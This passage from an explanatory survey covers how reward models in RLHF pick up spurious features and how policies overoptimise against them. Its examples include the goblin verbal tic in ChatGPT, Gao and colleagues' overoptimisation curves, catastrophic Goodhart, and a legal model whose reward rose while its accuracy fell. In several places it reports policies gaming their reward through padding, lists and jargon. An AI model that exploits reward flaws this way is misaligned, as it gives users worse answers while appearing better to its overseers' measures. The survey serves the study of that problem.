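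Neither "love" nor "freedom" is the correct answer, so favoring one over the other is not reliance on a spurious feature in Ye and colleagues' sense. It shows that when preference data contain little information about a question, the reward model's scores keep its starting model's leaning. However, one-word answers are far from normal use, and Christian and colleagues did not train policies to test whether the difference would appear in a chatbot's replies.

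Reward models also favor redundant whitespace and invented supporting details, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). The paper notes that these features tend to occur together and that each carries some information about quality. For example, a long response may also sound more confident, so even a careful test of one feature can pick up the effect of another.

### From a correlation to a habit

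A reward model gives weight to a surface feature because doing so helps it predict the labels. Suppose the better response is longer in 70 per cent of pairs, and the model's direct estimate of quality favours the better response in 65 per cent. If the two clues err independently, the best prediction adds their log odds. The quality estimate contributes log(0.65/0.35), or 0.62, and length contributes log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, so the longer response gets the higher score when the clues conflict. If the quality estimate were right 80 per cent of the time, it would contribute 1.39 and outweigh length, but length would still contribute 0.85.

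Length and formatting are easy for a network to detect, unlike quality. *SteerRM* (2026) found that several reward models represent formatting, such as bold text, similarly in their early layers. Singhal and colleagues tracked their reward models' predictions during training and found that the gap between the two responses' scores stayed close to zero for most pairs. When the models predicted a large gap, they usually favoured the longer response, including in most cases where they were confidently wrong. A small set of easy pairs may therefore have had a disproportionate effect on what the models learned.

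The weight becomes harmful once a policy can produce the feature without the quality that usually accompanies it. In the example, longer responses were better 70 per cent of the time because their writers usually had more to say. A policy can gain 0.85 points from padding alone. If β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of a padded answer over an equally good unpadded one by e^(0.85/0.5), or about 5.4. If the reference model pads 10 per cent of its answers, the trained policy pads 38 per cent. With β at 0.1, it pads almost every answer.

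Zhang and colleagues studied how one such correlation, between lists and preferred responses, carries over from the data to the reward model and then to the policy. They first removed every response containing a list from a public preference dataset. A reward model trained on the remaining data favoured lists 51 per cent of the time, close to neutral. They then added pairs in which the preferred response had a list and the rejected one was the same text without it. When these pairs made up 0.14 per cent of the data, at most about 100 pairs, the new reward model favoured lists 71.5 per cent of the time. At 0.7 per cent, it favoured them 77.5 per cent of the time. So few pairs probably had such a large effect because only the list could explain their labels and no other pairs contradicted them.

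Policies trained with the biased reward models used more lists and bold text. The effect was stronger when the policy kept generating new responses for the reward model to score than when it learned from one fixed batch. One round of this repeated training, with 20,000 prompts, produced about as much bias as fixed-batch training with 60,000, and further rounds increased it. Zhang and colleagues think this happens because a policy can change its formatting much more easily than it can improve its content.

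### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) gives a commercial example, explaining why the company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few creatures asked colleagues to include them in a check of verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175 per cent since the launch and "gremlin" 52 per cent, which did not seem alarming at the time.

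The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found the source of the words. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", instructed the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy responses made up 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". Per response, the word was about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in others.

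The instruction could explain some playfulness, but not why the creatures became more common with each new model. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the responses with those words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets audited. OpenAI did not publish the size of the difference in scores or explain how it had built the reward, which may have come from a language model following written criteria rather than from a model trained on comparisons. Either way, the reward favoured a feature that is a fair sign of playful writing when it appears once but a poor one when a model uses it constantly.

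OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but as mentions of goblins and gremlins increased in Nerdy responses during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without the instruction. The same network writes both kinds of response, and nothing in the reward discouraged the words elsewhere. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which rewarded responses contained the tic, the model produced it more often, and some of the model's output became training examples for later fine-tuning, which made the tic more common still. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", along with an unusual number of mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

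OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. Employees noticed the habit at once in Codex, where OpenAI added an instruction telling the model to avoid mentioning these creatures.

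## Why do reward models fail on text unlike their training data?

A reward model that relies on length can look accurate as long as longer responses are usually better. Suppose the longer response is better in 90 per cent of training pairs, and the model uses only length. It will score 90 per cent on held-out pairs from the same source, but only 50 per cent, the same as guessing, on new text where length and quality are unrelated. It will be just as confident on the new text, because it learned to give the longer response a reward higher by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, and so still predicts that people prefer it 90 per cent of the time.

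### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the text a reward model was trained on and the text it later scores. It takes three main forms. The prompts may be new, as when a reward model trained on everyday questions scores legal advice. The writer may be new, because preference data often contain responses from older models and the policy's writing changes during training. Or the relation between a feature and quality may change, as in the length example. In that case every prompt and response can look familiar, so a filter for unusual text will not detect the shift. Adding more varied prompts to the training data helps only if some of the new pairs break the correlation between the feature and quality.

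A reward can also predict quality well on a reference model's usual output and still be a bad training target. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Joshua Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible responses to one prompt. Each response's reward is 0.6 times its true chance of being acceptable plus 0.4 times a spurious feature.

| Response | Reference model's probability | True chance of being acceptable | Spurious feature | Reward |
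|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

This reward correctly ranks 92 per cent of pairs of different responses drawn from the reference model. It ranks every pair containing C wrongly, but C is rare, so nearly all the pairs compare A with B. Training with a moderate KL penalty (β = 0.05) raises the average chance of an acceptable response from 0.743 to 0.86, mainly because the policy replaces B with A. With β at 0.005, the policy gives C 69 per cent of the time and the average falls to 0.55. As β approaches zero, the average falls to 0.4. Gans points out that a change in the relation between the spurious feature and quality can do similar damage.

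### Equally accurate models that disagree on new text

A reward model that scores responses only by length and one that scores them by quality could be equally accurate on the same held-out pairs. Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the data do not determine which of several reward functions training will find. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues measured its effects in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). At each of three sizes, they pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model that differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each size and task.

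These reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4 per cent on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, they gave the highest score to different responses more than half the time.

Some of those choices may have been between equally good responses, so the scores are stronger evidence. Each reward model scored its own top choices higher than other reward models did, and the gap was much wider between reward models from different pretraining runs. The gap remained with larger models. The reward models' rankings of the policy's summaries also diverged during RLHF, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

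All 25 reward models for a task were trained on the same preference data, so differences in the data cannot explain why the choice of pretraining run mattered. A likely reason is that reward models inherit some biases from the language model they are built on, as Christian and colleagues found.

### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, examined which parts of a preference dataset a reward model learns as general rules and which it merely remembers. For each preference pair, they calculated its counterfactual memorisation:

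average P(chosen over rejected) when the pair is in the training data − average P(chosen over rejected) when it is not.

Suppose reward models trained on a preference pair give the chosen response an average 95 per cent chance of winning. If models that never saw the pair average 90 per cent, memorisation is the difference, 0.05, and those models learned nearly everything they needed from other pairs. If they average 30 per cent, memorisation is 0.65. Memorisation is also 0.05 when the averages are 20 and 15 per cent, although both groups of models then favour the rejected response, so the researchers analysed the two averages separately as well.

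The estimates came from training a reward model on each of 25 subsets of a dataset. Every pair was missing from five subsets. Each user's pairs were kept together so that a model could not learn a held-out user's tastes from that person's other choices.

They did this for two datasets. PRISM has about 57,900 pairs from some 1,400 people in 38 countries, who scored responses from 1 to 100. Each conversation began with responses from a pool of 21 language models. COMMUNITY, an English-language subset of Community Alignment, has about 137,000 pairs from some 770 people in India and the United States, who picked the best of four responses, all written by one Llama model. A small neural network then predicted each pair's results from features such as length, tone, the model that wrote each response and the user's background.

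The reward models memorised easy pairs. When a user strongly preferred one response, training on the pair greatly raised the model's confidence in that response, but the strength of the preference hardly affected predictions for unseen pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a waste of memory, since a good model would learn a general rule for obvious cases and memorise the difficult ones. In PRISM, the training objective may have contributed because it included the gap between users' scores. But the same pattern appeared in COMMUNITY, where the objective had no such term and the researchers estimated the strength of preferences from different users' choices on the same prompt.

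In PRISM, which language model wrote each response mattered most. The reward models responded to each language model's style, and on unseen pairs they favoured the language models that people usually preferred. They had to memorise the cases where a user chose the response from the usually weaker model. Relying on style works while the same 21 language models supply the responses, but it is unreliable on responses from a new policy.

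COMMUNITY contained a different artefact. The reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. These users' topics and English were similar to everyone else's, but nearly all of them had joined in a second recruitment wave. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models memorised a trait of that wave. But the wave was meant to find less educated users, so the effect of recruitment is hard to separate from the effect of education.

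For unseen pairs, the reward models used simple rules, favouring longer, more complex responses and ones that complied with the request. They memorised exceptions from their training data, such as a one-word answer or a refusal that a user had preferred. A model can therefore judge those exceptions correctly and still apply the simple rules to every new pair.

These reward models used a small Llama backbone with 1 billion parameters. The researchers trained them for three passes through the data to study memorisation, although accuracy peaked after one. By the end of training, it had fallen from 65 to 63 per cent on PRISM and from 72 to 69 per cent on COMMUNITY. In a smaller experiment on PRISM, a model with a 3-billion-parameter backbone had memorisation scores that correlated strongly with those of the 1-billion-parameter model, and the ranking of features was nearly the same. The larger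 model memorised slightly more and did little better on unseen pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues draw no conclusion about models above 10 billion parameters, and their analysis is correlational.

### Accuracy and confidence under shift

A reward model is well calibrated if responses it gives an 80 per cent chance of winning do win 80 per cent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers group predictions by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. The length-only model has an error of zero where longer responses win 90 per cent of the time, and an error of 40 percentage points where length is irrelevant.

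LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested an open reward model built on DeBERTa on pairs of English summaries. To separate the effects of new prompts from those of new responses, they machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German.

| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
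|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8 |

New responses did more harm than new prompts. In a further test, even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than the researchers expected, which may mean that the model was largely ignoring the prompt. Such a model copes well with unfamiliar prompts but also misses what the user asked for, a weakness Zhou and Li found in much newer reward models.

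A further test inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. With a few changes to the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With many changes, confidence also fell and calibration became excellent. Slightly unusual text may therefore be more dangerous than very unusual text. However, random edits are a poor substitute for text by a new writer, and the original labels may no longer be correct for heavily garbled summaries.

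Developers can improve calibration by rescaling the gaps between scores. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on people's conversations with chatbots, reports a calibration error below 3 per cent after rescaling. Accuracy was 87 per cent on the half of predictions with the widest gaps. But rescaling relies on the relation between gaps and correctness in one set of pairs, which may not hold elsewhere.

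Large margins between responses do not make up for poor coverage. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on several public datasets and tested them on prompts and responses from UltraFeedback, labelled by a Skywork reward model. Models trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF separated responses by reasonably large margins, yet did worse than one trained on SHP, whose comparisons were better connected to those in the test. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when a weaker model supplied the labels for training a stronger one. The stronger model could appear successful on pairs from the same dataset but fail on other preference datasets.

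### The same answer in another language

Recent multilingual reward models can give the same response different scores in different languages, even when they rank responses correctly within each language. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested four reward models on the same prompts and responses in 23 languages, using professional translations. Languages with a smaller share of web pages tended to receive higher average scores (rank correlation −0.81). Hindi, Arabic and Hebrew scored near the top, and English scored lowest.

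A reward model can score responses higher in one language than in another, and comparing two responses in the same language does not reveal this. One Skywork reward model correctly ranked 93 per cent of English safety pairs and 87 per cent of Ukrainian ones. But when the researchers accepted every response that scored above the median, 23 per cent of the English responses passed and 67 per cent of the Ukrainian ones did. In reply to a question about why free speech leads to hate speech, the worse response accepted the premise. It scored −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian, so it passed only in Ukrainian, although the model ranked the better response first in both languages.

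The Bradley–Terry loss allows such shifts because it sets no common zero across prompts, but this does not explain why text in rarer languages scores higher. Zhou and colleagues found that the models tended to give higher scores to text that was harder for them to predict, but that scores still differed by language after controlling for this.

A separate threshold for each language would fix the problem only if the filter could identify the language. When Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi content in English, a standard language-identification tool labelled 44 per cent of the prompts as English, and the acceptance rate rose from the intended 50 per cent to 75 per cent. They also warn that a policy could learn to earn reward by switching languages. Their main comparison does not test this because it translated the prompt and response together. Reward models can also rank responses less accurately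 outside English; *mR3* (2025) reports that existing models still perform worse in other languages.

### Long agent transcripts

Transcripts of AI agents differ from ordinary chat in form and length. They interleave messages with tool calls and tool output, and a fluent final answer may contradict what a tool returned several steps earlier. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of paired transcripts, 2 to 64 turns long, covering refusals, missing or irrelevant tools, complex plans and recovery from errors. About 70 per cent came from agents' natural attempts, and the rest contained deliberate changes, such as a dropped constraint or an invented tool result. The researchers controlled for length and formatting so that a reward model could not score well by relying on them.

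Scalar reward models, reward models that write out their reasoning and general language models acting as judges all performed poorly, and their accuracy fell sharply on long transcripts. This may be partly because longer transcripts are harder to judge, not just less familiar, since they have more places where an error can go unnoticed. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested language models that judge each step. On the longest quarter of transcripts, their accuracy on individual steps fell by 3.8 to 13.5 points, and their accuracy at finding the first error fell by 10.8 to 21.7 points. Training on agent transcripts should help with unfamiliar formats, but these results do not show how much of the decline it would remove.

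### Can disagreement reveal unfamiliar text?

If developers could detect unfamiliar text, they could send it to a person or give its score less weight. LeVine and colleagues tried a detector that uses only the reward model's scores for the two responses in a pair, −log(e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B))), which is high when both scores are low. Given one ordinary pair and one with translated responses, it identified the translated pair 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For translated prompts, the figure was 63 per cent. The scores' zero point is arbitrary, but moving it changes the detector's output.

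An ensemble, a group of reward models that score the same response, offers another signal. Suppose four of five members give an odd response a score of 0 and the fifth gives it 3. The average is 0.6 and the median is 0. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average gives −0.6, so this cautious score penalises the disagreement. If all five give it 3, every one of these methods returns 3, however bad the response is. (The members also need a common zero point for each prompt, which Eisenstein and colleagues secured by adding a small penalty that kept each pair's total score near zero.)

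Their ensembles of five reward models improved the policy's output. In best-of-n sampling of Reddit summaries with the largest reward models, summaries chosen by a single model beat the starting policy's ordinary output 85.3 per cent of the time. An ensemble whose members shared a pretrained base but had different fine-tuning seeds reached 87.3 per cent, and one with different pretraining seeds reached 90 per cent. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged these comparisons, so it may have shared some of their errors. Evaluating the RLHF-trained policies with a PaLM 2 model that had not seen those data revealed more reward hacking.

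Ensemble members that share a pretrained base start from the same internal representation of text, so they tend to make the same errors when scoring unusual responses. Pretraining each member with a different seed reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the members still share an architecture, a source of pretraining text and the preference data. RLHF against such an ensemble produced changes that the members all scored as improvements. About 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected responses in the helpfulness data used a list format, but about half of the policy's responses did after RLHF. Summaries doubled in length, except when the reward was for factual consistency, when they became shorter and left out numbers.

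*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this result mathematically. As an ensemble grows, the trained policy converges to the best policy for the members' average reward. That average approaches the true reward if the members' errors are independent and centred on zero, but any bias they share remains. If half the variance of each member's error is shared and half is independent, averaging five members cuts the total variance by only 40 per cent, and adding more can never cut it by more than half. Disagreement among the members reflects only the independent half.

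Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles of reward models estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They recommend methods that measure how far a response lies from the preference data. These methods need that data, which developers do not always release. The methods would also still miss a response that looks ordinary but comes from a setting where length no longer correlates with quality.

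## What happens as a model is optimised harder against a flawed reward?

Selecting high-scoring responses favours those the reward model overrates, even if its errors average zero over all responses. The harder developers select for score, the larger the average overestimate among the selected responses becomes. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

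### How much of a high score is real

A response's score is U = V + X, where V is its true value and X is the reward model's error. In the simplest case, V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. For this case, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for the average true value of responses with a given score.

To derive it, choose a number k so that V − kU is uncorrelated with U. Because X is independent of V, the covariance of V and U is var(V), while the variance of U is var(V) + var(X). So k must equal var(V) / (var(V) + var(X)). Jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so V − kU averages zero at every score, and

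average of V at score u = u · var(V) / (var(V) + var(X)).

The fraction is the share of the score's variance that comes from true value. If the errors have half the standard deviation of the true values, the share is 0.8, and a fifth of any high score is error. Measured in standard deviations of true value, the best-scoring of 16 responses then has an average score of 1.97 and an average true value of 1.58. For the best of 1,000, the figures are 3.62 and 2.90, so the overestimate grows from 0.39 to 0.72. Under these assumptions, harder optimisation always raises true value, but by less than it raises the score.

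### The overoptimisation curve

Checking this on real language models would require too many human judgements to be practical, because researchers need the true reward at many stages of optimisation. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as the preferred one. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of these pairs, with sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.

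The proxy's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fit the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain over the starting policy, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the results for 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot hold very close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite.

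For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). It falls back to zero at d = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5.

| Responses drawn per prompt | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.4 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| About 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
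| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| About 200 billion | 25.00 | 5.0 | 0 |

In this example, 16 draws achieve 79 per cent of the greatest possible gain. Losing the whole gain would take more draws than any developer could run, so drawing too many responses mostly wastes computation.

Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further than best-of-n can. The slope of its curve is α − β log d − β, so the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β times d. The gain falls to zero at d = e^(α/β), which is e times as far, or about 7.4 times as many nats. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8 after 20 nats and disappears after 148. Training can take a policy that far because each update builds on the last, and Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, estimates from their plots that reinforcement learning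 used about ten times as much KL as best-of-n. At equal proxy scores, though, the two methods look much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak, so the extra KL doesn't make it ten times as harmful.

### Larger reward models and more data

As the proxies grew, β fell smoothly, roughly linearly with the logarithm of their size. In reinforcement learning, the same α fitted proxies of every size. Halving β in the best-of-n example, from 0.2 to 0.1, would double the maximum gain and move the peak to 25 nats, which no practical number of draws could reach.

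Gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a 6-billion-parameter one, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was similar. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better.

More preference data also helped once a proxy had more than about 2,000 comparisons, but repeating the same data did not. The average loss on held-out pairs was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four, compared with 0.655 after one pass through 8,000. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. However, Gao and colleagues found no simple rule relating α and β to the amount of data.

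*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a scaling law for the greatest achievable gain in true reward. A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M responses. If true rewards are normally distributed, the best of 2M responses lies about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average, and labels that cover only those responses cannot help find a better one. A similar argument shows that a policy with a KL divergence of K nats from its starting point can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations. The smaller of the two limits applies. Developers should therefore increase the KL divergence they allow only with the logarithm of the dataset's size, since a larger divergence risks exploiting errors in the reward model without any prospect of further gain.

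To test the rule, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and drew up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The peak gain followed √log M closely, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99. R² remained around 0.95 when they added noise that reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost equally well, so the exact form is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises √log M by only 40 per cent. The researchers selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy, so the rule still needs testing in reinforcement learning.

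### Heavy-tailed errors

The normal model predicts that true reward rises steadily, so it cannot explain why true reward falls. One possible reason for the fall is that some errors are far larger than a normal distribution would predict. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct) as t grows. If the errors are heavy-tailed, an extreme score is much more likely to come from one huge error than from high quality.

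Suppose true value is normally distributed and the reward model scores it perfectly, except that it adds a random 10 to 1,000 points to one response in 1,000. If the highest-scoring of 10 draws is chosen, its true value averages 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. With 100 draws, the average rises to 2.3. With 1,000 draws, the set usually contains at least one of these errors, and the average falls to 1.2. With 10,000 draws, it is close to zero, the same as picking a response at random.

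A KL penalty does not necessarily stop a model from exploiting a flawed reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that if rewards under the reference model are heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. The proof moves a small amount of probability to responses with enormous rewards. Suppose the chance that a response from the reference model scores above t is 1/t³. A policy that gives responses scoring above 1,000 one time in 100 raises the average reward by at least about 10 points, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Giving responses scoring above a million one time in 100,000 raises the average by at least as much, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the chance fell as e^(−t) instead, either policy would have a divergence of about 10 nats.

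When such rewards come from errors, true value can stay at the reference model's level while the score rises sharply, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. But they also prove that if true value has no upper limit, and errors are light-tailed and independent of it, the best policy's true value grows without limit as developers relax the KL penalty.

The first theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. To see whether reward models have dangerous heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, Starling's scores looked roughly normal. Its scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify, but also consistent with light tails. An automated search for high-scoring strings found none that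 a policy could exploit for much reward. A policy that produced the best string 1 per cent of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

### Errors that depend on quality

The counterpart theorem implies that true reward should keep rising if the tails are light, yet Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues think it fell because errors are not independent of true value. Another possibility is that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones, but there are good reasons to doubt independence. A reward model that overrates padding makes its largest errors on heavily padded answers, which are worse because of the padding. In Gans's three-response example, the response with the most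 of the spurious feature was also the least likely to be acceptable.

In an example from Kwa and colleagues, light-tailed errors average zero at every level of quality but still do damage. True value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly, but it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 to responses whose true value is within 1 of the average.

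| Keep responses that score above | Their average true value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.34 |

Raising the threshold helps at first and then hurts, much like the curves from OpenAI. Of the responses that score above 3, 97 per cent are mediocre ones with a lucky error. (Kwa and colleagues state that the average tends to zero as the threshold rises. It actually creeps back up towards 1, the top of the noisy range, but never passes it.)

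Correlation between true value and error is not enough to make true value rise and then fall as the score increases. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies the case where the two are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. At high scores, the average true value is about (a + c) / (a + b + 2c) times the score. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25, so higher scores mean worse responses from the start. When the multiplier is positive, higher scores always help. A rise followed by a fall requires something that changes as the score increases, such as noise that varies with quality or a feature that helps up to a point and then harms.

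How far true value can fall also depends on how the reward model's errors relate to it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which extreme optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Heavy-tailed errors that are independent of true value produce the weak form, since true value falls back to the reference model's average but no lower. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form, in which large errors occur mostly on responses with little true value, so optimisation drives true value to its minimum. Lighter tails make it fall faster in their example, so light-tailed errors do not guarantee safety when they depend on true value.

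### Stopping early

The usual defence is the KL penalty, which Lambert describes as the most popular method in RLHF as of 2026. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had only the same effect as stopping training early. Policies trained with different penalties had the same gold reward at the same KL divergence from the initial policy, and a stronger penalty only made them settle at a smaller divergence. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

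Choosing when to stop optimising requires a measure the policy is not trained on. As Lambert describes in the lecture, Anthropic split its preference data in half and trained two 52-billion-parameter reward models. It then trained the policy against one and scored it with both. A widening gap between the scores is a sign of overoptimisation, but as with ensembles, this method does not detect errors that the models share.

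Accuracy can also fall while KL divergence stays small. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal-reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, its training reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. The logged KL divergence rose only from 0.0009 to 0.007, so even a limit of 0.01 would have allowed the fall, and only a direct check of accuracy could have caught it. (If the divergence was logged per token, as is common, the figure for a whole answer would be larger.) By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions was 43 percentage points below the original model's, and the answers were 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

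### Changing the reward or the penalty

Developers can put a ceiling on the reward so that no single error can dominate. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) subtracts the score of a reference response to the same prompt and passes the difference through the logistic function. Under Bradley–Terry, the result is the predicted chance that a rater prefers the new response to the reference. A lead of 5 points gives a reward of 0.993 and a lead of 50 gives almost 1, so the policy gains almost nothing extra from an enormous error. Kwa and colleagues agree that bounded rewards prevent catastrophic Goodhart, but say they discard real information when the stakes vary greatly. A trading agent with bounded rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. A ceiling also doesn't remove ordinary errors. If padding adds 0.85 points to an answer that would otherwise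 score the same as the reference, its reward still rises from 0.50 to 0.70.

A different penalty can also limit the influence of extreme scores. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalises a policy much more for making a rare response many times likelier. Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's probability by an exponential of its reward. Under the Rényi penalty of order 2, the multiplier is proportional to how far the reward exceeds a threshold, and is zero below it. If one response exceeds the threshold by 1 point and another by 10, the second response's multiplier is 10 times the first's. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, it would be about 8,100 times the first's.

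They tested this by raising a small reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping the sign, to give them heavy tails. A stronger reward model measured the true reward. With a KL penalty, true reward rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it generally rose and then levelled off. Raising scores to a power does not change their order, so best-of-n would pick the same responses, and the collapse came entirely from the size of the gaps between scores. The researchers note that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so the experiment shows what could happen rather than what usually does.

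Pessimistic rewards lower a response's score when the reward model is unsure of it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive one formula that covers several existing versions:

pessimistic reward = −β log(average of e^(−r/β)),

where the average runs over the plausible values of the reward r, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. If four members of an ensemble score a response at 3 and the fifth scores it at 0, the ordinary average is 2.4, but with β = 1 the pessimistic reward is 1.43. A very large β gives the ordinary average and a very small one gives the lowest score. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the caution into the reward model itself. Policies trained on that reward did better without a KL penalty than with one, while training on the ordinary reward without a penalty led to reward hacking.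 A confident mistake still keeps its full score.

### Collecting fresh labels

The most direct remedy is to collect new comparisons on the policy's latest outputs and retrain the reward model. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, if training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, and α and β stay the same in each, the total gain is k · (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). This exceeds the gain from a single round by βd log k. In the earlier example with α = 1 and β = 0.4, splitting the 20-nat run into four rounds would raise the gain from 1.8 to 4.3.

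Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on small models, using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model as the rater. After the first round, the gold score turned negative once KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence with every tested method of combining old and new data. Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best. Most methods improved little after the third round, and all of them still showed some overoptimisation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also concludes that retraining slows overoptimisation, but with diminishing returns.

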